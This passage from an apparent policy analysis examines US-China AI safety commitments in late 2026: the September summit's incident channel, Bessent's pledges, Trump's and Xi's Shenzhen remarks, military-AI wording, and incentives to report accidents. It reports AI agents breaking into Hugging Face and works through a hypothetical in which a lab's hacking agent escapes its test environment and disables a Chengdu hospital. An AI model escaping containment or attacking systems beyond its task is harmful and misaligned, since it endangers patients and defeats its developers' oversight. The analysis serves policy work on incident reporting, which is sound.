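Both governments could plausibly promise, without verification, to test AI models for catastrophic abilities and protect dangerous ones from theft. China already requires tests before public launches, and Washington has its own voluntary system. Sheehan's argument is decisive here, because a country that neglected such measures would endanger itself first. The promise would add little restraint, but it could help officials in each country defend the measures at home.

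The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use American methods to make their own models safer. This argument is persuasive for techniques that have little effect on a model's abilities, though someone would have to judge which techniques qualify.

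If a government weakened its own tests because its rival was moving faster, that would show that self-interest was not enough to maintain them. Anthropic did something similar when it withdrew its promise to pause and cited competition. If governments did the same, these measures would need reciprocal promises and some way to check them.

#### Warnings about accidents

Both governments have a reason to accept this promise unverified, since AI accidents have involved models from both countries. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents with models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Center for American Progress suggested an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* included incident notification in its plan for a permanent dialogue that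 would meet every three months, preferably in Switzerland. He drafted the plan with OpenAI's Astra model, on the grounds that AI should have a say in talks about AI.

The deciding argument for an unverified agreement to report accidents is that partial compliance still helps. If each government reported only half of its serious accidents, the other would receive half of the warnings and lose nothing by asking for them. But a country that obeyed a limit on development while its rival did not could end up worse off than with no agreement.

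Governments would still be tempted to hide accidents that embarrassed them or revealed a secret project. A quick warning about an accident the other side had not noticed would be strong evidence that the promise was working. If investigators traced a serious attack to a laboratory whose government had known and said nothing, the channel would need rules for preserving and sharing records.

#### Disclosure of tests

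The two sides would probably agree to explain how they test models, but they are less likely to disclose full results, which may reveal weaknesses or help a rival build the same abilities. Both sides showed signs of interest before the September summit. The Chinese post suggested joint testing, and Reuters reported that American officials had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

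Thorbecke's case for visibility supports disclosure, but it depends on the information being true. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes only the best three results tells others little, even if those three are accurate. Announcing the tests in advance would help, because observers could then notice missing results. American evaluators can already test Chinese open-weight models themselves, so unverified disclosure would be worth more to Washington than to Beijing, and Beijing might reasonably ask for something else in return.

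A small trial would provide better evidence than more statements. Each country could publish detailed results for two or three models and let the other's scientists repeat the tests, with supervised access for closed models. If the results matched, wider disclosure would be easier to accept. If they didn't match, or if a developer refused access after publishing, neither government should give unverified results much weight.

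#### Limits on development

Neither government is likely to accept a serious limit without a way to check it. Sacks's argument is decisive for such limits, although the possible gain from cheating matters more than whether verification is strictly impossible. Washington would fear losing its lead, and Beijing would fear that a secret American breach would make that lead permanent.

The Korea Times article on a "brake pedal" proposes starting with a slowdown and using the time to build verification. Governments would then take the greatest risk when they are least able to verify compliance. A pause of a few weeks would be safer to try, since it would use only part of the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their accidents that summer and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Those pauses show that short delays are possible, but the companies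 needed them for their own purposes and did not ask China to reciprocate.

Several developments could change the answer. Successful trials of monitoring equipment on large clusters would weaken Sacks's objection, at least for declared sites. Signs that self-improving AI was close to escaping control in Chinese laboratories would give Beijing the reason for urgency that Chan says it lacks. Beijing might also take a limit more seriously if the limit let China catch up in some respect.

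In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI predict that Trump and Xi would negotiate directly after an AI accident that killed many people, such as a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They dismiss a formal treaty, partly because the US Senate would have to approve it. Both leaders would want to stop AI development quickly, but the Harrises point out that the United States does not yet have the technology to be confident that China had stopped. Even the simpler monitoring devices would take months to build and install, so engineers would have to start on them before the accident.

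## What was agreed in Washington and Shenzhen, September to December 2026

Trade negotiators prepared the first AI agreement between the Trump administration and Beijing. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue in which each country could warn the other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade consultations. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed its senior trade negotiators had held their first AI talks with the United States.

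### The September summit

As the summit opened on September 24, Xi put AI first among the subjects the two countries should discuss and said they had a responsibility to keep it "always under human control". Trump had just written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes both men. Xi's remarks cast doubt on Trump's description of China's position.

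The White House published the American results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on September 25. Under the document's AI terms, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November. They would also create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

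Beijing confirmed the main points. CBS News reported that both governments announced the incident channel on September 26, along with faster work on military crisis communications. The channel is therefore better supported than anything the two presidents later said about AI in Shenzhen.

The U.S. and Chinese accounts differ on terminology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing said in its statement that it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters also reported. Bessent had used almost the same name, "the U.S.-China AI Dialogue", four days before the White House changed the name.

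The Trump administration uses the term "SI" for all AI, but most researchers reserve it for systems that nobody has yet built. If an ordinary AI agent escaped from a laboratory, a government that wanted to keep quiet could argue that the escape was not an "SI incident". Neither government has published a definition that would rule out that argument.

The dialogue's purpose is also loosely defined. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and the American text mentions benefits as well as risks. Officials could spend a whole session on medical research or access to chips and still keep their promise.

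### Bessent's speech and the missing session

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two countries had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that they "expect to exchange best practices" on testing new models before release and keeping people in command of the technology.

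Bessent described the incident channel as agreed and the exchange on testing as expected. If the exchange never took place, Beijing could say it had not promised one. Sharing *best practices* would also be a modest step, because a government can describe how it tests models without revealing the results.

The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November, but it is still unclear whether it did. That deadline was one of the most precise parts of the September text. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so Washington might count that meeting as the promised session. Coverage of the Shenzhen summit mentions no separate session of AI officials. China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13, The Straits Times reported. Beijing would have had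 little reason to hide a meeting of AI officials, though they may have talked without an announcement.

### The chip rules of November 16

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent the best American AI chips in data centres in other countries. Earlier export controls had stopped the companies from buying these chips but not from renting them. The rule also adds scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

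Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. So Bessent's department was tightening the controls that Beijing most resents while he was preparing the safety talks. One advantage is that an official who runs both policies can keep one from being traded away for the other. But Chinese negotiators might reasonably wonder whether what they tell him about their models will shape the next controls.

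The rule did not break any promise, because the September results put no limit on chip controls. Xi went ahead with the summit despite the rule. Similar controls had helped to end the Geneva talks in 2024, so his decision is some evidence that the new dialogue is more durable. But the trade truce, which expires in January, is probably a better explanation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expect Beijing to respond to further American restrictions with its own.

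Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. After the summit he said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks support this view. He defended cooperation with China on military AI and, in the same interview, said of the wider race, "We must stay ahead."

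### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. According to the Xinhua account quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal, and the passage does not record Trump's agreement to it.

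Trump's position is harder to establish, because he described it in several ways within two days:

- At the Asia-Pacific summit that week, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he said the technology had "some bad elements", according to VOA.
- He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, adds his condition that they should not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".
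- He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least some minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, gives this exchange in Chinese.
- On November 20 he told reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

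These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a president can reject rules written by an international body and still make a private bargain with one rival. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches, but the words "the two of us" suggest that Trump had such a bargain in mind. They also leave out Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization.

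Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September, when his only guardrail was the Justice Department. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) links the change to technology outages at home, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. It also notes that he gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. He had promised only to make a commitment later, and it is too early to say what would breach it.

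Trump may also have less power to carry out anything ambitious, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. He can run a dialogue or a hotline without Congress, but he would probably need legislation to make American companies obey a limit on developing AI.

### The pledge on military decisions

The most specific promise came from Bessent in a CNBC interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He described it in three ways that do not mean the same thing. Two weapons illustrate the difference. One is an AI-controlled gun on a warship that fires at incoming missiles too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot. The other is a swarm of drones that choose their own targets after a commander has ordered the attack.

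| Bessent's wording | Ship's gun | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Breach, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Breach, unless the order to attack counts |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed |

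The first wording, read strictly, might prohibit weapons that both navies already have, since automatic guns with simpler software have defended warships for decades. The third would permit almost any degree of autonomy once a person had given the first order. Neither country's armed forces could write instructions for their officers until they knew which wording the presidents meant.

"Involved" is a weak word here, because it covers even a commander who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions people must make.

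#### Did Beijing confirm it?

The public evidence for the pledge comes from the American side, and VOA found no written version of it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Bessent's account next to Xinhua's. In Xinhua's version, Xi speaks about keeping AI in general under human control. A Chinese official could truthfully say that Xi's statement covers military AI, or that Xi promised nothing about military AI.

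China has publicly confirmed this kind of pledge before. In 2024 its foreign ministry published the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons in nearly the same words as the White House. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments could evidently agree on a text about nuclear war at short notice, which makes it more striking that the United States and China did not publish one about military AI.

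Bessent did not necessarily invent the pledge. Xi may have agreed with a general remark by Trump and seen no reason to publish it, or Chinese officials may have wanted to settle the wording first. In either case, Washington would have little basis for holding China to the pledge. If China later fielded an autonomous weapon, it could deny having promised anything, and third countries would have no Chinese text to compare with its conduct.

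American behaviour will not settle the meaning soon. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The plan is compatible with Bessent's third wording but possibly not with his first. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. If it did, American courts and congressional committees could examine at least some of the Pentagon's conduct, and Beijing could cite a published standard.

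*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had still explained how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The simplest improvement would be for both governments to publish the same sentence about military AI after that meeting. This would need no inspectors, and if China refused, Washington would learn something about how seriously to take the Shenzhen conversation.

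### The four promises side by side

| Promise | Who has confirmed it | What would count as a breach | Who could see it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident warnings:** a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Both governments | Knowing of a serious accident that affects the other country and not reporting it, though the threshold is unclear | The victim, if it can trace the accident | No stated penalty; the victim could accuse the other publicly or stop sending its own warnings |
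| **Testing practice:** an exchange of "best practices" for tests before release | Bessent, as an expectation | Never holding the exchange, or holding one without useful content | Both governments, but outsiders only if one of them talks | The other side could stop sharing |
| **Military decisions:** human involvement, at least in major actions | Bessent; no known Chinese text | A major operation launched with no human involved | Almost nobody outside the armed force responsible | No stated penalty |
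| **Joint guardrails:** limits that Trump and Xi are "going to do" | Trump; Xi has spoken more generally of coordination and human control | Nothing yet, since they have not defined the limits | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

The incident channel comes closest to being enforceable, because the victim of an accident will at least know that something has happened. How much that helps will depend on the channel's details.

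### An accident at a hospital

Suppose an American laboratory is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes the test environment, hacks a hospital in Chengdu, China, and disables its patient records. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances go to other hospitals, and one patient dies on the way. Nobody in the US government ordered the attack or knows about it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose a standing body to handle such cases. It would agree on definitions, routinely share information, set procedures for notification, and hold consultations after an incident. A coordinating group would supervise subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists.

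#### Domestic reporting

Beijing would probably learn of the attack on the day it happened, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require the operators of important networks to report serious incidents within hours. Washington can send a warning only after the laboratory has noticed what its agent did and told the government. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack. A California law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Both deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the report may go to officials who have no contact with the Chinese government.

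For the first few days, the American government might be silent because it doesn't yet know about an incident. But the Chinese government couldn't tell this apart from a case where the White House had known since Monday evening and decided to wait. A promise to report incidents therefore needs a domestic rule requiring developers to tell their own government quickly. Without one, each government could avoid breaking its promise by making sure it never heard about accidents.

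#### The threshold

Berkowitz notes that neither government has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. In this case the laboratory may find on Wednesday that its agent contacted a computer in China, but not know that it belonged to a hospital. Criminals often attack hospitals with ordinary software, so investigators in Chengdu may not suspect AI.

If the rule applied only to confirmed AI incidents, both sides could wait for weeks before giving a warning. A better rule would require a warning whenever an agent has left its developer's control and may have reached systems in the other country, even if nobody knows what damage it did. This would produce some false alarms. A much lower threshold, such as any suspicious connection, might produce thousands of notices a year, and a duty officer could miss the one about the hospital. Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first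 among their four functions, which seems right because officials are unlikely to agree on a threshold during an emergency.

#### The contact point

Someone in Washington now has to call someone in Beijing. Noon on Wednesday in Washington is one o'clock on Thursday morning in Beijing, so the channel needs staff who work at night. They also need to speak both languages and be able to reach the investigators directly. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that how useful a hotline is depends on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it.

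Bessent and He Lifeng created the channel, but neither the US Treasury nor China's trade negotiators respond to cyberattacks. The Chinese might also suspect American military hackers of a cyberattack and use a defence hotline while the civilian channel carried a different message. Godek and Elmgren want to adapt the existing defence lines for military AI in the physical world, and to include military and civilian cybersecurity specialists in the new body. Military and civilian officials would have to agree on what to tell Beijing before either group called.

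Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side gets something from them. The maritime talks have lasted, but Beijing suspended them for almost two years over Taiwan. An incident channel would do better if its duty officers kept answering when the regular meetings stopped, and the two governments could state in advance that the officers will do so.

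#### The message

A useful first message would be short and cover when the agent escaped, whether it was still running, which network addresses and stolen passwords it had used, how to shut it out, and what the laboratory did not yet know. The American company could send this without revealing how it built its model, although its lawyers would probably want to review all of it.

Speed matters more than completeness here. If the laboratory sends the list of stolen passwords on Wednesday, the hospital can lock the agent out that day and other Chinese hospitals can check their own systems. A full explanation two weeks later might interest diplomats, but it would do little to protect the hospitals.

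#### The reply

Beijing should acknowledge the message, report the damage and promise to preserve its records. It also has to decide whether to believe the message. Chinese investigators could compare the addresses in it with the hospital's logs. A match would show that the Americans knew about the attack, but a spy agency that had ordered the attack would know the same addresses.

The laboratory's records from before anyone complained, including the test instructions and the agent's other targets, would be better evidence of an accident. If the agent had also attacked an American target, such as a dentist's office in Ohio, an American intelligence operation would look less likely. The laboratory could regularly deposit digital fingerprints of its logs with a third party, so that any later changes to the logs could be detected.

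It is just as possible that the United States would falsely blame China. On November 20, ten days after describing the alert channel, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. This was wrong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. If an agent disabled a hospital in Cleveland, an official who believed Bessent's claim might accuse Beijing before asking American laboratories whether any of their agents were missing.

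#### The review

A review some weeks later would establish when each government knew what, and it is the only step that could expose a late warning. For example, reviewers might find in the laboratory's logs that engineers told a federal agency on Monday night, but the agency waited until Friday to pass the warning on. Washington would then have broken its promise even though the warning arrived.

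The company might refuse to share those logs with Chinese officials, and if American officials asked for a Chinese company's logs, China's security services would almost certainly refuse. The two sides could agree on a narrower record, such as the time of each internal report, without technical details. They could also set a date for the review in advance, so that neither had to ask for one as a concession.

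### Why a government might warn its rival anyway

A government faces no penalty for skipping any of these steps, but it may still send the warning to protect itself. It mainly fears that the victim will trace the attack and conclude that it was deliberate.

Let B be the cost to Washington if Beijing reaches that conclusion, and A the cost of admitting an accident, including the embarrassment and any compensation. Let p be the chance that Chinese investigators trace the attack without help, and b the chance that Beijing believes a warning. If Beijing treats every attack that it traces after American silence as deliberate, silence costs pB on average. A warning costs A + (1 − b)B, because it admits the link and Beijing might not accept the explanation. Washington should therefore send the warning if:

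p > A/B + (1 − b)

The numbers below are invented, with B = 20 throughout.

| Case | Cost of admitting (A) | Chance of belief (b) | Warn if the chance of being traced exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 4 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Same accident, after years of honest warnings | 4 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Same accident, deep distrust | 4 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Accident that reveals a secret project | 14 | 0.8 | 90% |

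In the ordinary case, Washington gains from honesty even if the chance of being traced is slightly below half. A quick warning can also limit the damage, a benefit the formula leaves out. Beijing would have less reason to be angry about a hospital that recovers in a day than about one that stays closed for a month. But Beijing might guess that a traced attack was an accident even without a warning, in which case silence would hurt Washington less than the table implies.

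The last row is the most worrying, because accidents in secret or military projects may be the most dangerous and governments have the most reason to hide them. The third row shows how distrust can reinforce itself. A government that expects disbelief will stay silent more often, and each time others discover such a silence, the next warning becomes harder to believe.

The victim can change these numbers by how it responds to an honest warning. If Beijing responded to the message about Chengdu by demanding sanctions on the laboratory and publishing the logs, A would rise, and American officials would hesitate the next time. American aviation has handled a similar problem since the 1970s through a confidential programme run by NASA. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The two governments could adopt a modest version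 of this, in which a country that promptly warned of an accident might still have to pay for the damage but would not face new sanctions over it.
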